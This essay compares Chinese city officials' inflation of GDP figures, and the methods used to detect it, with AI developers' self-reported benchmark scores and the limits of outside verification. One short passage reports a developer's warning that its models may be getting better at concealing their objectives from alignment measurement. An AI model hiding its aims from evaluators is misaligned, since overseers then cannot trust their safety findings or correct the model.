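# Does disclosure need existing scrutiny? Chinese local GDP figures and AI developers' self-reported evaluations

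## What do a Chinese city's GDP figure and an AI developer's test score have in common?

Organisations publish many of the figures that other people use to judge them. Until 2020, Chinese city governments calculated their own gross domestic product (GDP), which is the value of what an economy produces in a year, less the goods and services used up in producing it. When artificial intelligence (AI) developers release a model, they announce its scores on tests that they usually ran themselves. A figure or finding that a party publishes about its own performance is a self-report. The trouble with self-reports is that a mayor hoping for promotion and a developer hoping for customers both have reasons to want a high number, and both help produce it.

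Misreporting means publishing a figure that is more favourable to the reporter than the truth. The crudest way is to invent the figure. A reporter can also publish only the flattering results, or choose a method that produces a better figure.

A popular remedy is disclosure, which means making a claim or the data beneath it public. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, studied how well it worked in 292 Chinese cities from 2011 to 2019, as city governments began publishing economic figures on WeChat, the country's most widely used social media platform. Exaggeration of GDP fell in cities where residents took an active part in public affairs and rose in cities where they did not. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to scrutiny, which means outsiders examining a disclosed claim and challenging it. Disclosure makes scrutiny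 possible but does not ensure that it happens.

AI developers disclose a great deal, and some of their claims are checked far more than others. So if the Chinese finding holds up, it may help us decide which ones to believe.

### How a city arrived at its figure

The cities are prefecture-level units, which rank between provinces and counties and include towns and farmland as well as the city proper. Each had a statistics bureau that calculated the city's GDP. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) calculated national GDP separately, and for years the provinces' figures added up to more than the national one.

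The local bureaus were formally branches of the NBS and had to follow its procedures. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes them as belonging in practice to local government, which supplied their budgets, assessed their staff and decided promotions. A statistician who found disappointing growth had to report it to the people whose careers it would damage. *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification* (Ni and Jiang, 2024) cites anecdotal evidence that bureaus also had to show their figures to the local government before sending them to the centre, and that the local government could adjust them.

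The calculation started from production. Large industrial firms, large service firms and qualified construction firms answered surveys, and the bureau added estimates for smaller industrial firms and records from other government departments. GDP counts only value added, roughly a firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. After 2008 the main industrial survey no longer included value added, so the bureaus estimated it from each firm's gross output. In the national tables for 2007, value added was 23% of industrial output. At that ratio, a factory that overstated its output by 100 million yuan would add about 23 million yuan to its city's GDP without anyone at the bureau changing a figure.

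Bureaus also measured GDP from the spending side, by estimating consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. This total should match the one from the production side, and in a well-run system a mismatch would be a warning. But local consumption and investment together usually exceeded local production, and the bureaus assigned the difference to net exports, which included trade with the rest of China as well as with other countries. Hardly anyone could observe that trade, so the net export figure could hide an exaggerated investment figure.

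The NBS knew about the bias and did not simply add up the localities' figures. It produced its own national total using firm-by-firm survey answers, economic censuses, and records of land sales, vehicle registrations and foreign trade. Hsieh and colleagues doubt that these corrections were large enough after 2008. The corrections were also made to the national accounts, not to the city's own published figure.

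### Why officials exaggerated, and how

The level of government above appoints Chinese officials, who do not face competitive elections. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, followed the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995 and found that promotion became more likely, and removal less likely, as the economic performance of a leader's province improved. Shi, Chang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern between 2002 and 2013 among city party secretaries, the highest-ranking local officials. Average growth over a secretary's time in office mattered much more than the level of GDP per head in a given year. These findings are correlations, and some scholars put more weight on factional ties. But officials only need to believe that growth helps for the incentive to work, and they have more control over this year's growth figure than over who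 their patron is.

Ni and Jiang turn the contest into a small model. An official chooses an amount of effort, e, which produces real growth of g(e), and an amount of falsification, f. Superiors see only the sum, g(e) + f. Two officials compete for one higher post, and in the simplest version the first official's chance of getting it is

p = (g(e₁) + f₁) / (g(e₁) + f₁ + g(e₂) + f₂).

Each official tries to maximize pV − C(e, f), where V is how much more the higher post is worth and C is the burden of working and cheating, including the risk of getting caught. Suppose falsifying adds ½cf² to C, so that each further bit adds more than the last. The official then stops where a little more falsification would add as much to C as to pV, at f = (∂p/∂f) × V / c. A larger V raises falsification and a larger c lowers it. Under the formula for p, a rival's invented growth also lowers an honest official's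 chances exactly as real growth would.

In data on 287 cities, Ni and Jiang found that younger leaders delivered more real growth and falsified less. Career prospects alone would predict the most falsification from younger leaders, because they have the longest time to enjoy a promotion. Ni and Jiang attribute the result to younger leaders finding real growth easier to deliver, which leaves them less need to falsify. Zhou and Zeng (2018), as summarised by Ni and Jiang, test the promotion motive more directly. Mayors still young enough for promotion reported GDP 2% to 3% higher than mayors past the age limit, while growth in night lights (satellite readings of brightness after dark) was only 0.5% higher.

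The simplest method was to make figures up. Caixin Global's *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* describes a district government in Shanxi province that invented 5.04 billion yuan of investment projects and 1.8 billion yuan of government revenue. The officials punished included the head of the district statistics bureau and the leader of an NBS survey team, so the central agency's local presence had offered little protection.

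From 2012 large firms had to send their data straight to the NBS through an online system meant to bypass local officials, which gave those officials a reason to influence the firms instead. That year Henglan, in Guangdong province, reported industrial output of 8.51 billion yuan, but NBS auditors put the real figure at 2.22 billion, according to Ni and Jiang. Caixin Global describes 39 companies in Hengshan county, Hunan, that together reported output of 4.4 billion yuan when the true figure was 580 million. Some firms elsewhere kept reporting output while their production lines were idle.

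Some firms cooperated willingly. Under a practice called "returned tax", officials encouraged a company to write fake invoices, taxed the imaginary income, and handed the money back as subsidies. The government could report higher revenue, and the company ended up better off. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that its cities and counties had commonly falsified fiscal data from 2011 to 2014, and that other economic figures were also unsound. The worst penalty under party discipline was expulsion from the Communist Party, and milder cases ended in a warning.

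Double counting is harder to call dishonest. A company may have its head office in one city and its factory in another. If both cities' bureaus count the factory's output, each can defend its own figure, and the error shows only when someone adds the two figures together. An official who notices the overlap has no reason to give up the disputed output, so even honest confusion over method tends to inflate the total.

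### What an AI developer publishes

Suppose a company wants to show how well its model writes software. It takes 100 bugs from real programs, each with an automatic check that passes only if the bug is gone. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark.

A model takes the test through a harness, which is the software, tools and settings that give it each bug report, let it open and edit files, and stop it when time runs out. The model might fix 60 of the 100 bugs with one try at each, but 70 if the company gives it five tries and counts the best one. Both scores are true, so a reader who sees only "70%" needs to know about the five tries. City statisticians had similar latitude when they estimated the output of small firms.

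The company puts its score in a launch announcement and usually puts fuller results in a system card, a document reporting the model's test results and safety findings at release. If a different organisation then runs the model on the 100 bugs, that is a third-party evaluation.

Several organisations do this regularly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out the organisation's benchmarks, general settings, prompt wording and rules for extracting answers from models' replies, which is most of what another tester would need to repeat the work. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranks models on tests that the firm runs and, in many cases, wrote. In early October 2026 its overall index had Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.90%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 63.13%. With gaps that small, a modest change of harness could plausibly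 reorder the list.

Developers also decide which tests to mention. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks, 63.2% of which appeared in only one developer's announcements. They think the highlighted results are a chosen subset of the companies' internal tests, and that the choice serves market positioning more than comparison. They excluded system cards, so their finding covers only what developers advertise, not everything they disclose.

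Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering, public since October 2026, gives some idea of how much money a good score can bring in. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of the year came from business customers who pay according to use. Much of the revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, described buying the shares as partly a bet that Anthropic's models will stay good enough to justify premium prices.

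Analysts use benchmark scores to judge how durable an AI developer's competitive advantage is. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, gave Anthropic 9.0 on this measure and cited its lead on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

It is less clear how many sales a higher benchmark score brings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' in practical use, though he also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Businesses that use a model every day form their own opinion of it, so an inflated score probably matters most to customers who haven't yet tried the product and investors who never will. High scores presumably also help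 with hiring, since researchers like to work on leading models and often own shares in their employer, but that is an inference from what staff stand to gain.

### Which claims an outsider can check

Verifiability is the likelihood that an outsider who examines a claim could show that it is false. Developers' claims vary widely in verifiability and rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to check.

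1. A score on a public benchmark for a model that anyone can download. An outsider with enough computing power can get both the model and the questions and run the test again, and the downloaded copy will not change in the meantime. Of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues studied, 104 were of this type.
2. A score on a public benchmark for a model available only as a paid service. An outsider can still buy access and run the test, but the developer controls which version of the model answers and which settings are on offer, and can withdraw the model altogether. If the outsider gets a lower score, the developer can blame the harness, sometimes rightly.
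3. A score on a private test. The developer keeps the questions to itself, often for a respectable reason, because a model that meets the questions in training can memorise the answers. Outsiders can write a similar test of their own. They cannot repeat the original.
4. The result of a safety test that needs special access. To learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon if its refusals failed, a tester may need a version with the safeguards off, which developers do not normally sell. The check then depends on the permission of the company under examination.
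5. A claim about internal practice. Anthropic told investors, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported, that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research. There is no test to rerun here. An outsider would have to see the company's own records and watch how its staff work.

In the same prospectus, however, Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how aligned its models are, meaning how far they pursue the aims their developers intend, may decline because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. A developer in that position could publish a false safety finding in good faith. This would not be misreporting in the usual sense, and more honesty from the developer would not prevent it.

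City GDP's place in this ranking depends on who is checking. Residents generally cannot recalculate the figure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so for them it resembles a private test in that they can see the result but not most of the material behind it. However, they can see that a factory has closed and report it, and a senior NBS enforcement official has named such reports as an important source of leads on falsified statistics. An NBS auditor with the firms' returns could prove the exaggeration in Henglan.

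Many claims near the top of the list may also never be checked. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a downloadable model, but doing so takes effort, and 231 benchmarks were in circulation in a single year.

### Three ways to read the question

Put exactly, the question is whether disclosure makes self-reports more accurate only where outsiders already examine and challenge them. Much hangs on "already".

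Taken strictly, the claim that disclosure needs existing scrutiny means that people able and willing to challenge a figure must be in place when it appears. Without them, whoever reports it gains an audience that won't challenge it. A government that believed this would build up independent testers before requiring developers to publish their evaluations.

It could also mean only that scrutiny must accompany disclosure. Nobody would need to have been checking before disclosure began, as long as somebody checks the claims as they come out. One law could require developers to publish and pay for evaluators at the same time.

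The third possibility is that disclosure can create scrutiny. Residents, journalists and competitors cannot challenge a number until they see it. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI would have little to do if developers released no models. If this is right, publishing may be worthwhile even when the public is indifferent, because people may later take an interest.

Evidence from Liaoning weakly suggests that disclosure can create scrutiny. The first city in the province adopted WeChat for official communication in 2013. Wang and colleagues found that the share of comments on government message boards complaining of discrepancies in official data then rose sharply and stayed above its earlier level. They attribute the rise to existing civic engagement that now had an outlet, which fits equally well with the strict reading that disclosure needs existing scrutiny. One province's trend cannot settle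 the question, especially since Liaoning officials were falsifying data on a large scale in those years, which gave residents more to complain about.

To tell these interpretations apart, a researcher would need to measure scrutiny before, during and after publication. If nobody checked some places' figures before they were published, but people began checking them afterwards and the figures then became more accurate, scrutiny would not have had to exist before disclosure.

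## How can outsiders tell that a GDP figure is exaggerated?

To test whether scrutiny makes a Chinese city's GDP figures more accurate, researchers need a way to judge their accuracy. Outsiders don't know the city's true GDP, so researchers compare the published figure with measures that should rise and fall with GDP and that local officials could not easily alter, such as tax receipts or the city's brightness at night.

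Some of these comparisons concern the level of GDP and others its growth, so their results are not interchangeable. Suppose a city's true output rises from 100 billion yuan to 104 billion, and its statistics bureau overstates both years by 10%. The bureau publishes 110 billion and 114.4 billion, which gives the correct growth rate of 4%. To publish growth of 6%, it would have to claim 116.6 billion in the second year, an overstatement of about 12%. An official who wants to add two points to growth every year must therefore overstate GDP by a larger percentage each year, and a successor eventually inherits the overstatement.

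### Adding up the provinces

The simplest check is to compare the sum of the provinces' published GDPs with the national figure, which it should match. In the first half of 2017, the provinces' GDPs added up to 38.51 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *National Bureau of Statistics to Add Oversight on Local Math* (2017). That was a little under 1% more than the NBS's national total of 38.15 trillion. Li Xiaochao, a deputy head of the NBS, said that other countries have such gaps too, but admitted that China's had grown too large.

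The gap was often wider in earlier years, and its direction changed. Hsieh and colleagues found that the provinces' total was 4% to 6% below the national figure in the mid-1990s, overtook it after 2003, and was about 5% above it from the mid-2000s. So the gap is a poor measure of dishonesty. Some of it comes from two places counting the same output, and its size also depends on how accurately the NBS calculated the national figure. Nor does it show which provinces are responsible.

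The gap between the provinces' combined GDP and the national figure helps show where in the accounts the problem lies. After 2003, all of the excess on the production side came from industry. On the spending side, the provinces' investment figures exceeded the national one by about 13% of GDP in 2016, while their consumption figures matched it. Investment, where the discrepancy was largest, was also the hardest part of the accounts for others to check. According to Hsieh and colleagues, bureaus estimated consumption from household surveys but took investment from local governments' unaudited reports on their own projects.

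### Following the tax receipts

Adding up local figures cannot show whether the national total is too high. Economists once checked that total against survey records of individual firms, but the NBS restricted access to those records after 2007. Hsieh and colleagues used value-added tax receipts instead. China charged this tax at 17% on most industrial goods until 2018, and local governments had to pass most of it to the centre (75% before 2016), so a city that invented receipts would have owed the centre a share of money it never collected. If tax rates and enforcement stay the same, receipts from industry should grow about as fast as industrial output.

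Tax receipts from Chinese industry grew by about 5.3% a year from 2009 to 2016, 3.4 percentage points slower than official industrial output. Industry made up roughly a third of the economy, so replacing its official growth with the growth of its tax receipts lowers national growth by about 1.1 points a year. A similar correction to wholesale and retail trade brings the reduction to 1.5 points, and correcting construction as well brings it to 1.8. On this estimate, the economy grew by 9.65% a year from 2010 to 2016 before adjusting for inflation, compared with the official 11.50%.

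The NBS kept taking about 5% off the provinces' total, while Hsieh and colleagues estimate that the provinces were overstating output more and more. The exaggeration that the NBS didn't remove inflated the national growth rate.

The estimate is reliable only if the tax system did not change, and David Dollar doubted this in a comment published with the paper. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government brought back tax exemptions for some exporters. Exports could then recover without bringing in more tax, which would lead this method to underestimate output.

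A second estimate by Hsieh and colleagues can be used to test this objection. They measured how provincial industrial output moved with electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade and other indicators before 2008, then used that relationship to predict later output. In the version that leaves out tax and night lights, predicted growth in 2010–2016 averaged 10.88%, only 0.62 points below the official rate. Dollar showed that nearly all the disagreement between the two methods comes from 2010 and 2011, when the tax method implies that growth was overstated by 3.3 points a year and the other method implies that it was slightly understated. For 2012–2016, the tax method puts the overstatement at 1.3 points a year and the other method at 1.0. An overstatement of about one point a year is therefore easier to defend than the 1.8 points in the paper's abstract.

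Tax receipts are also less reliable than they look. Wei Xiong, another commentator on the paper, noted that several regions had admitted inflating their tax revenue along with their GDP, despite the cost of doing so.

### Electricity and the political calendar

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the party secretary of Liaoning and later China's premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made". He preferred to look at electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans, according to the embassy's cable, which WikiLeaks later published. He thought the cargo and loan figures were fairly accurate because railways charge by weight and banks charge interest.

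Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, turned this preference into a test. For 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, he subtracted growth in electricity consumption from growth in GDP. The difference is weak evidence of exaggeration by itself, because a province that shifts from steel to software will see GDP grow faster than electricity use even if its figures are accurate. Wallace therefore looked at when the difference changed, expecting officials to exaggerate most in years when their province got a new party secretary or governor, because careers were then at stake.

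In those years GDP growth rose by about one percentage point relative to electricity growth. The result held after Wallace controlled for industrial growth, income per head, the size of the service sector, and lasting differences between provinces. In quarterly data the effect was between 1 and just over 1.5 points, enough to move a middling province into the group of fastest-growing ones. The gap between GDP growth and electricity growth then fell by nearly 2.5 points in the year after a change of leader, which fits the idea that a new leader benefits from a low starting point.

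An outgoing leader might also produce a burst of real growth that uses little electricity, for instance by spending on services. Wallace found that services and construction did not explain the pattern, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. More basically, the test detects only the extra exaggeration in years of leadership turnover, so a province that exaggerated its growth by the same amount every year would pass.

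A slump in heavy industry can reduce electricity output much more than GDP, because heavy industry uses a lot of power. This could explain an often-cited divergence from the start of 2009, when China's electricity output was about 10% lower than a year earlier, yet official GDP growth never fell much below 7%. Wallace thought it hasty to infer fraud from a single episode like this, so he looked for a pattern that repeated across provinces.

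### Results that just reach the target

Chinese cities and provinces announce a growth target early each year. If nobody manipulated the figures, reported growth should fall just short of the target about as often as it just reaches it. Accounting researchers used this reasoning earlier to catch companies that turn a small loss into a small profit.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, found that cities met or narrowly beat their targets about five times as often as they narrowly missed them. For provinces, the ratio was about four to one. An early draft (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2014) gives the provincial counts for 2002 to 2012: 17 results at or just above the target and 4 just below. In the draft, city results also cluster at round numbers, with cities beating their targets by a full percentage point unusually often and by 0.9 of a point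 unusually rarely. The draft's ratio for cities was about ten to one, twice the published figure, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

A ratio of five can also suggest more manipulation than there was. Suppose 50 cities would naturally land just below their targets and 50 just above. If 30 of the first group inflate their figures enough to meet their targets, there will be 80 narrow successes and 20 narrow misses. Successes are then four times as common as misses, but only 1.6 times as common as they would have been without manipulation.

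Researchers make the second comparison with bunching estimation. They fit a smooth curve to the distribution of results well away from the target, extend it through the range near the target, and count how many more results fall there than the curve predicts. Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, applied this method to more than 300 cities and found 1.5 to 2 times the expected number of results just past the target. Gong, Shen and Chen (2025), in *Target-based GDP manipulation*, used the same method and found that cities manipulated GDP to reach their targets, but did so less and less over time. They attribute the decline to superiors giving economic performance less weight when assessing local governments, and to a move to softer targets.

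These results show that officials cared about reaching the target, but not that they lied to do so, because a city can also reach its target by producing more. Chen examined this possibility with over 300,000 yearly records from manufacturing firms. Where a city had only just met its target, firms' reported output jumped, and so did their energy use and pollution, which are harder to fake. Chen estimates that more than 80% of the jump was real production, including goods that piled up unsold. The estimate covers only manufacturing firms in cities near their targets, not everything in a city's GDP, but it seriously weakens the case for treating bunching as a measure of false reporting.

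Governments could also raise growth honestly, though this was expensive. Stanford SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy* describes cities that spent more, sold more land and borrowed more when growth looked too weak. From 2011 to 2019, the average city's underlying growth fell short of its targets by a total of 18.4 percentage points, and efforts to close these gaps added local debt equal to about 14% of national GDP.

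Lv and colleagues tried to separate real growth from invented growth. They used electricity, freight and bank lending to predict each province's growth, and treated whatever the prediction missed as the part that officials might have made up. The pile-up at the target appeared only in this leftover part. However, the three indicators accounted for just 9.4% of the variation in growth on average, so the leftover part also contained nearly everything that makes one province grow faster than another. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether officials made up growth.

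Company accounts contain traces of both false and real growth. In *GDP growth and earnings management*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that firms were more likely to inflate their revenue and to overproduce in provinces that were growing more slowly than the country or their neighbours. Inflated revenue puts false data into the statistics, while overproduction really does add to GDP, whether or not anyone wants the goods.

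### Light seen from space

When an economy grows, people usually switch on more lights, and a satellite can record them without relying on anybody's statistics office. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil made this a standard tool in 2012. Their basic equation relates each country's GDP in each year to its brightness:

ln(GDP) = β × ln(lights) + country effect + year effect

Because the equation uses natural logarithms (ln), the coefficient β is roughly the percentage by which GDP rises when light rises by 1%. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as heavier use of street lamps, and the year effect accounts for changes common to all countries, such as a new satellite.

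Suppose β is 0.3, so that a country that becomes 10% brighter should have grown by about 3%. If its government reports 5%, two percentage points are unexplained. The gap can be far larger. *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013) recounts that one country's official growth averaged 10% a year from 1992 to 2006, while the estimate from lights was 3.3%. But a mismatch may mean only that a country keeps poor records. Burundi's official figures showed its economy shrinking by 0.3% a year while its lights implied growth of 2.9%, and few governments would fake a decline.

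Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, wanted to separate poor records from political exaggeration. He asked whether the same increase in light went with more reported growth in dictatorships than in democracies. This requires two more terms:

ln(GDP) = β × ln(lights) + γ × A + δ × A × ln(lights) + country effect + year effect

The variable A measures how authoritarian a country is, say from 0 for a full democracy to 1 for the strictest dictatorship. The coefficient γ allows for dictatorships to have higher or lower GDP at any given brightness. The important coefficient is δ, an interaction effect, which is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of another. If β is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, a 10% rise in light goes with 3% growth in a full democracy and 4% in the strictest dictatorship. If nothing else explains the extra percentage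 point, the dictatorship has overstated its growth by a third.

Martinez estimated that dictatorships overstate their GDP growth by about 35%, so one whose economy really grew by 4% would, on average, report 5.4%. Because this is an average across dictatorships, it cannot be used to work out how far any one country's figures are wrong.

Several results in the working version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), make it less plausible that dictatorships simply grow in ways that produce less light. Martinez looked at 179 countries from 1992 to 2008 and found that differences in industry, urbanisation or access to electricity did not account for the extra growth. The extra growth was larger in the year before an election. It appeared in investment and government spending, which statisticians take largely from the government's own records, but not in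 private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners' records can help confirm. It also did not appear in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's strictest standard for publishing economic data, though governments with honest figures may be the most willing to sign.

Governments publish figures for every part of GDP, so disclosure alone cannot explain why some are more exaggerated than others. The figures that are harder to verify are exaggerated more, as in the Chinese provinces, where investment figures were out of line but consumption figures were not.

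Researchers have also used lights within China. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) compared counties' reported growth with their growth in light. As a check on their main measure, Wang and colleagues found that cities' reported GDP exceeded a prediction from lights by about 2.3 percentage points on average from 2011 to 2019. That prediction assumes that light and output have the same relationship in a single city as in the whole country. It also uses national GDP as its standard, so if the national figure is too high, the true excess is larger.

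Satellite data on night lights work better for averages than for catching a particular city in a particular year. A new office full of programmers may add a lot to GDP but hardly any light. Satellites also change. Hsieh and colleagues had to fill in a break in the series in 2010, and their data ended in 2013. Even so, outsiders can check a city's statistics against physical evidence that its government does not control, and there is no real equivalent for AI developers' test scores.

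### What officials actually admitted

Writers often overstate the scope of confessions, so these may not settle whether a GDP figure is exaggerated. Caixin reported the early 2018 admissions in *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined*.

| Place and date | What officials admitted or corrected | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Liaoning, January 2017 | Some city and county officials had made false claims about fiscal revenue and other data from 2011 to 2014 | The "other data" could be almost anything |
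| Inner Mongolia, early 2018 | Industrial value added in 2016 was 290 billion yuan, or 40%, lower than first reported | This is one part of GDP and not the total |
| Binhai New Area, Tianjin, early 2018 | GDP for 2016 was 33% lower than first reported | Officials also changed the method, leaving out some activities of companies registered in Binhai |

Later accounts have exaggerated what Liaoning admitted. Chen writes that the province's governor admitted to fabricating both fiscal revenue and GDP by more than 20%. Caixin reported that the governor, Chen Qiufa, spoke of fiscal revenue and other data. The 20% figure comes from an earlier report by the state news agency Xinhua on fiscal revenue in three north-eastern provinces. Liaoning probably did inflate its GDP, but the main evidence is how the figures changed afterwards.

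According to Hsieh and colleagues, Liaoning's revised GDP for 2016 was about 22% below the previous year's official figure, and Inner Mongolia's for 2017 was about 11% below. These drops include any real change in the two economies between those years. The researchers' tax-based estimates were published after the revisions, so they did not predict them, but they also identify both provinces as heavy exaggerators. However, they put the overstatement of 2015 GDP at 9% for Liaoning and 15% for Inner Mongolia, although Liaoning had the larger drop. The tax method seems better at finding suspicious provinces than at measuring how far their figures are off.

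Binhai's 33% cut is harder to interpret. Its officials spoke of "wringing out data inflation", but they also stopped counting some business that companies registered in Binhai did elsewhere, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the cut removed invented output. The city of Tianjin, which includes Binhai, maintained that its own GDP figure had been correct.

Politics also affects when regions confess. Caixin attributes the admissions of 2018 partly to pressure from Communist Party discipline inspectors and partly to fear that a coming economic census would expose the false figures. Xiong noted that regions typically confessed after their former leaders had fallen in corruption cases, and that a poorer-looking region could ask the central government for more money. New leaders therefore had a reason to overstate how much the old figures had been inflated. They had also inherited a GDP level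 that their predecessors had pushed up year after year, and could either maintain it with more false figures or blame the previous leaders and start again from a lower base.

Admissions prove that officials falsified figures, and sometimes reveal how, but they cannot show how common falsification was. Places with less political turmoil or luckier leaders may have falsified their figures just as much without admitting it.

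### Can the national figure be right when the local ones are wrong?

Several economists have tested China's national figures and found little or no exaggeration. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) used night lights as an independent guide to the economy and concluded that China's GDP growth may be understated. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015) used other countries' records of their exports to China, which Chinese officials cannot alter, and found official GDP more informative after 2008 than before. According to Lv and colleagues, Mehrotra and Pääkkönen (2011) combined many economic indicators and found that the result followed official GDP closely.

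None of this is evidence that the cities reported accurate figures. The NBS removed part of the local excess, so a city's figure could be much too high while the country's was about right. A well-made national total also counted output only once when two provinces both claimed it. Exaggeration varied by province too. Dollar observed that much of it came from ten provinces in the north-east and the interior, while the big coastal provinces seemed to have good data. He included Shandong in the coastal group, but Chen reports that after the next economic census Shandong cut its 2018 GDP by 12.8%, partly to remove duplicate and inflated figures.

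National statistics can also miss real output. In the published discussion of Hsieh and colleagues' paper, the economist Eswar Prasad pointed to China's fast-growing service sector, where small private businesses are hard to tax and easy to overlook. An earlier revision of the service figures had raised measured GDP by several percent. Uncounted restaurants in one city could offset invented factory output in another, so the national total might be nearly right even if both cities' figures were wrong.

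Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a reliable figure. If official growth rises and falls with imports and freight, it is informative about booms and slumps, but it could still be a percentage point too high every year. Tests of movement and tests of level can therefore give opposite results for the same numbers. Officials may also smooth the figures, understating growth in good years and overstating it in bad ones. The NBS has its own reason to avoid awkward results, because the central government announces a national target in advance.

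Recent estimates remain far apart. For 2025 the NBS reported growth of 5.0%, in line with a target of about 5%. BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, estimated about one point less, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026). The research firm Rhodium Group estimated 2.5% to 3% because it thought investment had collapsed in the second half of the year, according to The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025*. Even for one of the most closely watched economies in the world, skilled outsiders can differ among themselves by more than a percentage point.

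For insiders, the obstacle to checking the figures could be legal. Prasad recalled a senior Chinese official who distrusted the GDP figures, devised his own measure and presented it to the State Council, China's cabinet. Two weeks later the NBS wrote to him that only it could lawfully gather GDP data.

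## Why might publishing a figure make it more honest, or less?

An official who inflates a GDP figure runs some risk of exposure, though satellite data and tax records seldom prove that a single city exaggerated. Publishing the figure raises that risk because more people can examine it, but also raises the possible reward because more people may be impressed. Economists and political scientists have worked out when each effect should outweigh the other.

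### When a lie pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Applied to misreporting, and leaving aside the effort of falsifying, this means that a lie pays when

gain > chance of exposure × penalty.

Suppose an inflated growth figure improves an official's career prospects by the equivalent of 100,000 yuan, and exposure would cost the official 2 million. The official gains from lying, on average, if the chance of exposure is below 5%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 2.5%, so in theory a government could deter lying with very few inspectors and very harsh punishments.

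In practice, the chance of conviction and the severity of punishment may not be interchangeable. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects the number of offences more than severity does. Penalties are also limited, since the Communist Party can expel an official only once and a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

The usual argument for disclosure is that it makes a false figure more likely to be exposed, at little expense, because the public does the checking. But disclosure doesn't change the gain from falsifying a figure, and the argument assumes that readers can tell whether the figure is false.

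### Why silence can give a seller away

A separate argument for disclosure concerns people who cannot lie but can keep quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples afterwards, so the seller cannot use a false label, but can leave the label off or write something vague such as "at least three".

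Suppose buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds 50 apples. A seller with more than 50 will then label the box to get a better price. The boxes still unlabelled hold 50 or fewer, about 25 on average, so a seller with 30 now has a reason to label too. This repeats until only empty boxes are unlabelled. Buyers who follow this reasoning will assume that an unlabelled box is empty and that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six.

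Economists call this unravelling. If it works, a law against lying is enough, and nobody needs to make disclosure compulsory.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport it. The salesman ends up revealing everything relevant. Milgrom acknowledged that the verification assumption was extreme, because buyers must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

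Milgrom then changed the model so that the buyer could take in only a limited number of facts, and in that version the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If an AI developer has comparable results from 20 tests and its readers will look at only five, it publishes the best five. A careless reader takes those five as typical. A careful reader who knows that the developer ran 20 tests concludes that the other 15 results are no better than the worst of the five, but outsiders usually don't know how many tests the developer ran.

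Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed evidence from healthcare, education and finance and found that unravelling often fails in practice. One possible reason is that some sellers have never measured their own quality, so silence may mean ignorance rather than bad news. Another is that people are not suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which some participants held private information and others had to guess it. The informed participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they accurately predicted how the guessers would react. Many guessers trusted silence too much unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses.

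Buyers of apples get that feedback whenever they open a box. Residents reading about their city's GDP may never learn the true figure.

### When nobody can count the apples

If buyers could never open the box, a seller with no apples could write "100" on the label. Sensible buyers would then ignore all labels, including the true ones, and sellers would gain nothing from honesty. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." The claim is too vague for a patient to check, and understanding the details that would support it might take years of medical training.

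Grossman's remedy is to attach a promise to something people can observe. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but can easily see when it breaks down. A maker of good cars can therefore afford a generous warranty against breakdowns, and buyers will suspect that a maker who offers less builds worse cars.

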